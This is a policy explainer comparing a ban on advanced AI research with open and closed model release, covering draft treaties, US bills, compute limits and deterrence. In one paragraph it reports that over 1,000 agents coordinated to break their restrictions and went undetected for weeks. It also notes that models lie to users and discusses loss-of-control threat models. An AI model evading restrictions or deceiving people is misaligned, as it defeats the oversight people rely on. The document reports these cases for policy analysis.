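# Banning advanced AI research compared with open and closed release of models

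## The three policies and the risks they are meant to reduce

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. People who fear what these labs may build mostly argue over three policies. A research ban would make it illegal to do work that advances AI towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under open release, a lab publishes its models so that anyone can download, run and study them. Under closed release, a lab keeps its models on its own servers, and people can use them only through those servers.

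### What an AI lab produces

A lab's main product is a model, a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and generates an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. The model acquires its behaviour in training, rather than from engineers writing it out line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in stages. The lab first gathers a very large collection of text, images and other data. It then runs the model over that data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the model's processing nodes. In post-training, the lab refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer and penalising those they do not. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars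 to develop from scratch.

The weights are those connection strengths. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and together they hold what the model has learned. They are stored as numbers in a file. Nearly all the expense is in producing the file, and copying it costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the lab's help.

Interpreting the numbers is much harder. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out. A lab therefore finds out what it has made largely by testing it. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organisations that want development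 stopped.

Most users only use a model through a system the lab builds around it, with a chat window, web access and often filters that block harmful requests and replies. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around models such as GPT-5. The filters are separate from the model's weights, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get them.

### Who gets a finished model

A user of a closed model sends a request to the developer's servers and receives a reply. The developer can log or refuse the request, suspend the account, or replace the model with a corrected version for all users at once. In 2026, Anthropic found people using its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development and banned their accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic could see the misuse because the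 requests passed through a system it controlled.

Someone with an open-weight model can do several things that a closed model's user cannot:

- run it on private hardware, so that sensitive data stays at home and no developer sees the requests;
- examine its internal computations directly;
- train it further on new examples (fine-tuning) without asking the developer, whereas some closed providers offer fine-tuning only through their own service;
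- remove its safeguards, including the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper. A company controls how you deal with the helper if the model is closed, but you can take it home and do what you like with it if the model is open. The company also cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A hosting site can delete its copy of the weights, which deters casual users, but people who already have the file can keep it and post it elsewhere.

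There are other arrangements between these two. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access, and people commonly call four of them closed: no outside access, access through one application, access for other companies' software, and access that includes fine-tuning on the developer's servers. A lab can also release a model in stages, to progressively larger groups. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), an assessment of open-weight AI and its regulation, rejects a simple choice between open and closed as a basis for policy.

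The most restrictive option is internal deployment only. The developer uses the model for its own work, which can include research on the next model, and gives it to nobody else. Many models go through a period of internal deployment before release. This keeps the model away from outside criminals, unless they steal it, but also from outside researchers.

At the other end of the range, people often say "open source" when they mean "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate one for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must therefore provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Where the developer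 cannot share some of the data, a full description is enough. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition, because Meta publishes the weights under a restrictive licence and without the training code. OECD's *AI openness* questions whether a term from software fits AI at all.

An open-weight release gives recipients one model, which they can use and alter. A full open-source release also gives them the method for making it, which they can use to make another model if they have enough chips and data.

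### What a ban would forbid

Proposals for a research ban differ in how long it would last and in how much it would cover.

A permanent ban on superintelligence has no end date or exit condition. A temporary pause stops advanced development until something specific happens, such as the arrival of a regulator with working rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that has been before the US Congress since September 2026, combines the two. Other proposals set the condition so high that the pause could last for decades. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text of a one-sentence statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025. The statement would keep superintelligence illegal until there is strong public support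 and broad scientific consensus that its development will be safe and controllable. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions that include years of success in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

A slowdown is milder than any of these. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments before training or internal deployment and let the government block unsafe models. It might also make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Casar replied that AI too powerful for humans to control must be banned outright.

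The simplest proposals for a ban limit training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, sought a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues want to stop certain research as well. As methods improve, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to about a third of its previous level each year, on the estimate they use. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable models every year unless work on better methods also stopped. Their proposal would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing AI models.

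That last provision shows how much a ban can leave undecided. A ban determines what anyone may develop, but a release policy is still needed to determine who gets what the labs have developed. Each position on a ban is compatible with more than one release policy, and each release policy is compatible with more than one position on a ban.

| | Permitted models are open | Permitted models are closed |
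|---|---|---|
| Labs may develop ever stronger models | Anyone can download each new model after release | Labs offer each new model from their own servers, or keep it for internal use |
| A ban stops development past a set limit | Anyone can download models within the limit, but nobody may train stronger ones | Labs offer models within the limit from their own servers, but nobody may train stronger ones |

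A supporter of a ban can therefore also support open release of today's models. Under a ban, labs could also keep their weights secure but publish their methods and experiments, so that outsiders can judge how close the work is to the limit. Publishing methods is hard to reconcile with the broader kind of research ban, because published improvements in training help anyone who wants to evade a ceiling on computing power.

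Open release would also make a ban harder to enforce. Inspectors can watch a few companies with large data centres far more easily than every owner of a downloaded file, and those owners can go on modifying their copies during a pause. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to get government authorisation to distribute advanced models as well as to develop them.

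### Three risks

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot stop. Bengio and colleagues identify three conditions for it: the systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so. A ban mainly limits capabilities, while release policy mainly affects opportunity, because it influences how many copies run, where, and under whose supervision.

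Experts disagree widely about this risk. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Events in 2026 made the capabilities look less remote. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, more than 1,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break their restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to find out. This was a serious failure of oversight, but far from a permanent loss of human control.

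Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example in cyberattacks or with biological weapons. It doesn't require the AI to fail, since a model can cause harm by doing exactly what a dangerous user asks. The risk therefore depends heavily on who has access to a model and what safeguards it has, and release policy affects both. A ban would limit how much help the strongest available model could give, but it would not address models already released unless it also restricted their use.

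Concentration of power is the risk that AI gives a small group control over everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that, on the present course, a private company would build superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it. Governments could also use AI for mass surveillance and propaganda. Open release spreads capability beyond the companies that train models, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values it as a check on government control over access to information. But it spreads power only partially, because people who download the weights still need chips to run a large model at scale. A ban would keep superintelligence out of private hands, but it would give the state new powers to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous.

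Competition between labs makes all of these risks worse. A lab that spends six more months testing may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not, so each has a reason to cut precautions even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Bengio and colleagues call the result a race to the bottom. Less testing makes it more likely that a lab deploys a system it cannot control, and hurried safeguards are easier for criminals to get around. The effect on concentration of power is mixed. No lab dominates while several stay level, but the prospect of a decisive lead makes winning more valuable and increases the fear of losing to a hostile government. Open-weight developers also compete, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they trail the best closed models by only months on cyber tasks.

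### How to compare the policies

A policy that would remove a great deal of risk is worth little if no government will enact it, or if it fails once enacted. The question is which policy lowers the total risk from AI labs most, given how likely governments or labs are to adopt it and how likely it is to work. A simple expression keeps the parts separate:

expected reduction in risk = *a* × [*w* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *h*]

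Here *a* is the chance that the policy is adopted, *w* the chance that it works once adopted, *r* the risk it removes if it works, and *h* the risk it adds if it fails. For example, a ban could have a large *h* if law-abiding labs obey it while a secret project continues.

The comparison is sensitive to the estimated chance of adoption, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a ban would remove 90 per cent of the risk, has a 5 per cent chance of adoption and a 50 per cent chance of working if adopted, and does no harm if it fails. Its expected reduction in risk is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 2.3 per cent. A rule on release that would remove only 10 per cent of the risk, but has a 50 per cent chance of adoption and the same chance of working, has a slightly larger expected reduction of 2.5 per cent. If the ban's chance of adoption rises from 5 to 10 per cent, its expected reduction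 doubles to 4.5 per cent and exceeds that of the release rule.

Nobody can estimate these values with much confidence, and people also disagree about how to weigh the three risks that *r* adds together. Someone who thinks loss of control could end in extinction will weigh it far above the other two, while someone who finds that implausible will care more about misuse or about who holds power. The policies' chances of adoption also depend on one another. Some advocates of open release claim that open models build the evidence needed for a later ban. If so, releasing models openly now would raise *a* for that ban.

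## How a ban on advanced AI research would work

A ban reduces risk only if governments can tell whether people are obeying it. Most proposals start with specialised chips, because large numbers of them are harder to hide than ideas or software. The most detailed is the draft international agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The Sanders–Casar bill, which Congress has not passed, would apply in the United States and set prison terms for people who break its rules.

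### The draft international agreement

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its executive council. The council could admit other powerful states later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Both countries have to take part because a halt by only one would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint US–China halt without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up too.

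The central rule is a training-compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The draft sorts training runs by size:

- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run;
- below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval and nobody monitors the run.

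Labs have already trained models above the upper limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. Both are open-weight models, and the agreement would ban training any more at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and setting it too high could be disastrous. They call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

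To enforce the limit, coalition governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Police and intelligence agencies would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use, inspections and tips from whistleblowers. They would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier because few companies make them. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (a widely used AI chip from Nvidia), or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

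Inspectors at these facilities would check what the chips are doing, mainly to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). At first they would need continuous physical access, because an owner could defeat today's remote checks by not updating the chips' software. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips themselves, which would permit more uses with fewer inspections.

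The agreement would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence, chiefly work on better algorithms for general-purpose models, and research that would make violations harder to detect. The second kind would presumably include ways of training one large model on many small, scattered groups of chips. The ban could later extend beyond deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks, if another method looked likely to lead to superintelligence. Governments would monitor compliance through interviews with researchers, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research.

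People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues focus on restricting training because controls on inference would be more invasive. Public models such as R1 and gpt-oss-120B would still work on private machines, and an owner with 16 or fewer H100s could run them outside any monitored facility. This matters little if today's models are safe enough, which is an assumption behind the agreement. But Scher and colleagues warn that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too. If that model's weights were public, governments would have to monitor every machine able to run it.

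### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill's temporary pause and its permanent ban cover different systems. The pause applies to advanced AI systems, which the House version, H.R. 10538, generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit in the draft agreement. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold each year. The Senate version is S. 5493, and both bills are in committee.

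The pause would start immediately and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). After that, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Regulators would have full access to the company's systems, staff and facilities.

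This exit condition is much weaker than the one in the draft agreement, where development resumes only after years of success in alignment. A well-funded department could end the American pause fairly soon, before anyone has solved alignment. Congress could also extend the pause indefinitely, without voting to do so, by refusing to fund the department.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence, which the bill defines as either a system that outperforms human thinking in most domains or tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. According to Tom's Guide, the bill would prohibit developing, acquiring, deploying and distributing such systems. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify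 the system's own functions. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, Casar told reporters that the bill also bans "AI building AI". He meant recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors.

Company decision-makers and individuals who work for no company could go to prison for up to 20 years for recklessly violating certain provisions. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its charter and have to surrender its technology to the government for destruction. Sanders says he modelled the penalties on those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

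On these terms, the bill would considerably restrict open-weight models above the threshold, even though its restrictions apply to advanced systems in general. During the pause, a US lab could not publish the weights of a new model above the threshold, because that would deploy an unreleased system. People who had already downloaded an older one could probably keep running it, but they could not lawfully fine-tune it, and fine-tuning is a large part of what makes open weights useful. Websites that host the weights might need government authorisation, since the bill would require it for distributing advanced models. After the pause, a lab would need approval to publish weights, and the department would have to decide knowing that it could never recall the model once they were published.

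The department's emergency powers would also work badly on open-weight models. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or shut it down. The developer of a closed model could comply, but the publisher of an open-weight model could not do any of this to other people's copies.

R1 and gpt-oss-120B were both trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the pause would not apply to them at first, although they exceed the draft agreement's limit. The ban on precursor characteristics, which does not depend on training compute, could still cover them.

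In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a similar proposal, a bill against superintelligence drafted by the non-profit ControlAI. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Why advocates want to ban research as well as training

Advocates want to ban research mainly because algorithmic progress, the improvement in training methods, gradually weakens any fixed limit on compute.

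Effective compute is a way to measure this. It multiplies the operations a developer actually uses by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a run at a fixed limit has *g*ᵗ times the effective compute it had at the start. The time until the same limit allows ten times as much is the solution of *g*ᵗ = 10:

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g*

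Scher and colleagues take *g* = 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the limit allows ten times the effective compute after about 2.1 years. The other values in the table are illustrative. The last column applies the same formula to a factor of 100. It shows how long it takes until a 10²² FLOP run, which the draft agreement leaves unmonitored, achieves what a 10²⁴ FLOP run achieves today.

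| Yearly gain in efficiency (*g*) | Years until a fixed limit allows 10 times the effective compute | Years until a 10²² run matches today's 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24.2 | 48.3 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

A value of 6 is plausible for a single year. Ho and colleagues estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues worry more about such jumps than about steady progress, because a jump could defeat the agreement with little warning. A value of 60 would need something new, such as AI systems doing most of the research themselves.

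Governments could instead lower the limit each year to keep pace. But if the gain were threefold each year, the smallest group of chips they monitor would also have to shrink by two-thirds each year. The 16-chip threshold would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years, and ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

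The American bill would meet the same problem through its yearly adjustment. To hold effective compute constant at this rate, the department would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year. R1 and gpt-oss-120B would then count as advanced systems, even though neither model had changed.

A research ban is meant to lower *g*. The top two rows of the table show roughly how far it would have to fall. If a ban cut *g* from 3 to 1.5, a fixed limit would still allow ten times the effective compute in under six years. A halt of several decades, which Scher and colleagues think may be necessary, would require a *g* near 1.1 or further cuts to the limit. Researchers also need compute to test new methods, so the training limit alone might cause some of the slowdown, but nobody knows how much.

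*Why a research ban?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for a ban by citing the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, which made it practical to train useful language models on commercial hardware. The page argues that if another paper made powerful AI trainable on consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become much more oppressive and would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares do not know whether AI is one breakthrough or five away from being able to improve itself, so they treat every new algorithm as a step towards the danger.

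The weakness of this argument is that the ban would cover too much. Much of the research that makes training cheaper also makes harmless AI cheaper, and a law cannot easily separate the two. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their restriction may have to be fairly broad within AI, though they expect negligible damage outside it. Their best reply is that the alternatives are worse for anyone who accepts the need for a long halt, because a compute limit without a research ban either weakens every year or leads to the surveillance of ordinary computers. This reply is much less persuasive for a pause of a year or two, since a fixed limit would still work reasonably well for that long with a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency.

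### Stopping before the system exists

The other serious bills in Congress rely on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Such regulation works only if the tests reveal the danger and the model does no serious harm while the lab is building and testing it. Scher and colleagues doubt that tests will reveal the danger, because the field has no reliable way to predict when a model will acquire dangerous capabilities. A ban doesn't depend on such tests if it stops development well before models become dangerous.

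A ban also does not require anyone to have solved alignment, because nobody would be building a superintelligence that had to be made safe. Some labs hope to have AI systems do the alignment research, which might make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work with far more caution than the field shows today, but they worry that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and that stronger ones may themselves be misaligned. That is a good reason not to rely entirely on the plan, though it does not show that the plan would fail.

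A ban does not depend on labs choosing to stop. A lab that stops voluntarily falls behind the others, and its leaders may believe that somebody else will build the technology anyway. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part for this reason. A law that binds every lab removes that reason for continuing. Casar says that no other industry regulates itself according to its own tolerance for risk.

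These advantages last only as long as the ban does. If the ban collapsed after ten years and alignment research had made no progress, labs would face the same problem with better chips. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They want the agreement to permit a long halt from the start, since governments could end it early.

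Postponing a ban to collect better evidence of danger makes it harder to enforce. During the delay, chips spread to more owners, and governments may build secret facilities. If someone trains a dangerous model before the ban begins, the ban has to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones.

### Hidden chips

The chip rules would fail if a government or company hid enough chips. Scher and colleagues therefore favor searching for existing chips. They reject tracking only new chips, which would be simpler and would soon cover most chips, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. They also reject voluntary registration because the US and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. They think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but admit that it is hard to predict how well the search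 would work.

By a rough calculation, about 290 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, and they would cost about $9 million at the 2025 price. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and the calculation assumes that the run achieves 40 per cent of that. A cluster of 290 chips is much easier to conceal than a frontier data centre with tens of thousands.

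An owner who kept to the 16-chip allowance would need almost five years for the same run. But those 16 chips could pass 10²² FLOP, the level at which a developer needs approval, in under three weeks. The draft's chip rule therefore leaves some medium-sized runs outside the facilities where inspectors would see them.

With today's methods, a training run at the limit that escaped detection would probably not produce a superintelligence, since labs have already trained models at several times 10²⁴ FLOP without producing one. Inspectors therefore mainly have to catch projects that use thousands of chips, which are the easiest for them to find. This margin of safety shrinks as methods improve, so the chip rules depend heavily on the research ban.

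Existing chips also make it easier for a country to abandon the agreement openly. It could start a large training run at once, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild the chips and factories if governments had dismantled them. Scher and colleagues propose keeping the chips so that people can go on using AI, and they rely on other states to intervene in time.

### Research on a small scale

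A few people with a new idea are harder to find than a data centre. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms, and that some might share results through an underground network. But it argues that most people avoid serious crime, so a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations, and the police and intelligence agencies would deal with the rest. Scher and colleagues add that there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant experts, so governments could keep track of them.

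The 99.9 per cent figure is a guess. If it is right, about 20 people out of 20,000 would still be working, and they could find an important method. But they would have no legal way to publish and few chips for testing their ideas. Research would probably go much more slowly than it does now, which is all that the advocates claim. Whether it would be slow enough depends on the value of *g* that determined researchers could sustain in secret, and there is no evidence on that.

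AI systems could weaken the argument from small numbers. A person with a capable model and a few chips might do work that once needed a team, and inspectors cannot interview every copy of a model. Scher and colleagues recognise that AI able to automate much of AI development could offset restrictions on hardware, and they want the halt to come before such systems exist. Sanders and Casar claim in a press release (*Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Orlando Advocate) that current models can automate research to build smarter AI. If they are right, the halt may already be late. An effective research ban would then also need some control over how people use existing models, which would be hard to apply to downloaded weights.

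### Defining superintelligence

There is no agreed test for superintelligence, and the proposals define it differently. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. An early summary of Sanders and Casar's American bill covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill they introduced three weeks later covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The change probably excludes many systems that the first version would have banned, but a court would still have to decide which domains count and which humans to compare the systems with.

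The list of precursor characteristics gives regulators something more specific to look for before superintelligence arrives, but read literally, it could cover models already in use. Current models sometimes lie to their users, and the press release for the bill claims that models can create new viruses. Yet Casar has promised that "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT". The list is compatible with that promise only if the department sets a minimum level for each characteristic, such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Developers would need to know those levels in advance, because the penalties include prison terms of up to 20 years.

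The draft agreement relies less on the definition of superintelligence, because its main rules concern quantities that inspectors can count. A prosecutor would have to prove only that a developer had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, not that the model was superintelligent. But the limit also stops large models that would have been harmless. The research ban has no numerical limit, so somebody would still have to judge whether a particular algorithm "materially" advances AI towards superintelligence.

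## When a ban would fail or make things worse

A ban with clear definitions and competent inspectors could still increase the risk from AI. It could stop careful developers while careless ones carry on elsewhere, or give governments powers that they abuse. The medical advances lost could also outweigh the gain in safety. How serious these problems are depends largely on which countries join. A unilateral ban binds only one country's labs, while a verified international ban binds all the leading AI powers and lets each check on the others, for instance through the inspections and chip tracking in the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

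### Giving up the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and Amodei believes it can be built safely.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the US alone stopped for a year, Chinese labs could catch up and then take the lead, which is why MIRI's draft agreement needs China as a founding member.

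In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the worry about China seems to be about a pause that China does not join. He wants Dario Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. If Amodei would still oppose it, his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence that labs can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence in Amodei’s essay.

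Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, thinks the objection is weak even against a unilateral ban. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate with the former White House adviser Dean Ball, he separates two races with China. One is for economic and military dominance, which a country wins by building powerful tools it can control. The other, which he calls a suicide race, is to be first to release a superintelligence nobody can control. He is confident that the Chinese government would never let a Chinese company build something that could overthrow the Communist Party.

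His evidence for this is thin. He relies partly on a story from Elon Musk, who told him that senior Chinese officials looked dismayed in 2023 when Musk warned them that a superintelligence would end up running China. Even if the story is accurate, it does not show what Beijing would do if its own labs promised that they could keep control. Delaney writes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. That gives them less reason both to race for it and to sign a treaty against it.

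Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, wants one country to go first anyway. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, he proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. ControlAI's draft bill would also start with national law. Most of the leading labs are American or Chinese, so Britain would give up little by going first, but its ban would also remove little risk unless other countries followed.

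### Stopping the careful labs first

Anthropic's strategy assumes that a careful company at the frontier improves the whole industry, because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Amodei (2026) warns in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* makes a cruder version of the argument, that if superintelligence is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it.

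A good objection to voluntary pauses is that they bind only the labs that choose them. When Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, no other lab had to wait. A law would stop both careful and careless labs, at least within its territory.

The objection still applies to anyone who evades the law. A developer that hides from inspectors also hides from outside safety evaluators, and it can't publish its safety work for others to check. A ban could therefore reduce the number of projects but still raise the total risk if the remaining few were much more dangerous than the ones it stopped.

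How much this matters depends on how safe the careful labs are. Ball suspects that none of the leading US companies would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the maker of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if it had known about the harm. A well-meaning lab could likewise release a dangerous model without realizing it.

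### Secret and state-run projects

Ball expects a ban to create a monopoly. He argues that speculation can't show whether superintelligence is safe, so somebody has to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting to find out. Under a ban, only a specially approved group could do so, which might leave a global governmental cartel in sole possession of the technology.

This is a serious problem for the Future of Life Institute's statement, which would keep the ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe. It is less serious for MIRI's plan. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, says that governments would not be allowed to build superintelligence either. But MIRI's researchers would also lift their ban eventually, after enough success in alignment. If nobody may build superintelligence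 in the meantime, the evidence for lifting the ban has to come from theory and from weaker models, which might behave differently.

A government might also sign a ban and keep working in secret. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider this likely under any voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the moratorium. They call a treaty without verification "toothless", since each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

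### Whether rivals would let each other defect

Hendrycks and colleagues expect other states to oppose a defector. A state that built a superintelligence could dominate every other state if it controlled the system, and would endanger them all if it lost control. Either outcome gives its rivals reason to sabotage the project. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

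A rival would start with espionage. It could then use insiders or hackers to quietly spoil a training run, attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and, as a last resort, bomb the site. Moving the data centre deep underground would offer limited protection, because construction could take three to five times as long and the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars.

If this is right, it weakens the objection to a unilateral ban, because a country that had stopped its own labs could still sabotage a rival's. Sabotage could also be used to enforce a verified ban. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt unless they could detect violations and stop them. MIRI's position is partly similar. Its *Refining MAIM* (2025) begins with Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium whose members would be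 willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Critics doubt that such threats would work. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, argue that a state has little reason to give in, because stopping its programme would leave it about as badly off as having the programme sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would slow a determined state even if the threat did not deter it, and that protecting a project takes resources away from research. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, thinks a rival might also have too little time to respond, because AI systems that improve themselves could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years.

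Deterrence also depends on states reliably observing each other's progress, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes that they can. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if labs became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a standoff probably safer than an arms race, but warns that states could still build misaligned systems under it.

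Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

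That estimate is for a standoff without a treaty. A treaty would probably improve the odds, because it would settle in advance what counts as a violation. Under MIRI's draft, for example, any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be a violation. Without a treaty, a state can expand its data centres and training runs gradually, and there may never be an obvious moment for a rival to act.

### Cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention

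The Biological Weapons Convention is an example of a ban without inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972 and has prohibited its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons since 1975. More than 180 states have joined. The United States had already renounced its offensive programme in 1969 and then destroyed its stockpile. No government today openly claims to have biological weapons, so the treaty has at least helped to make them illegitimate.

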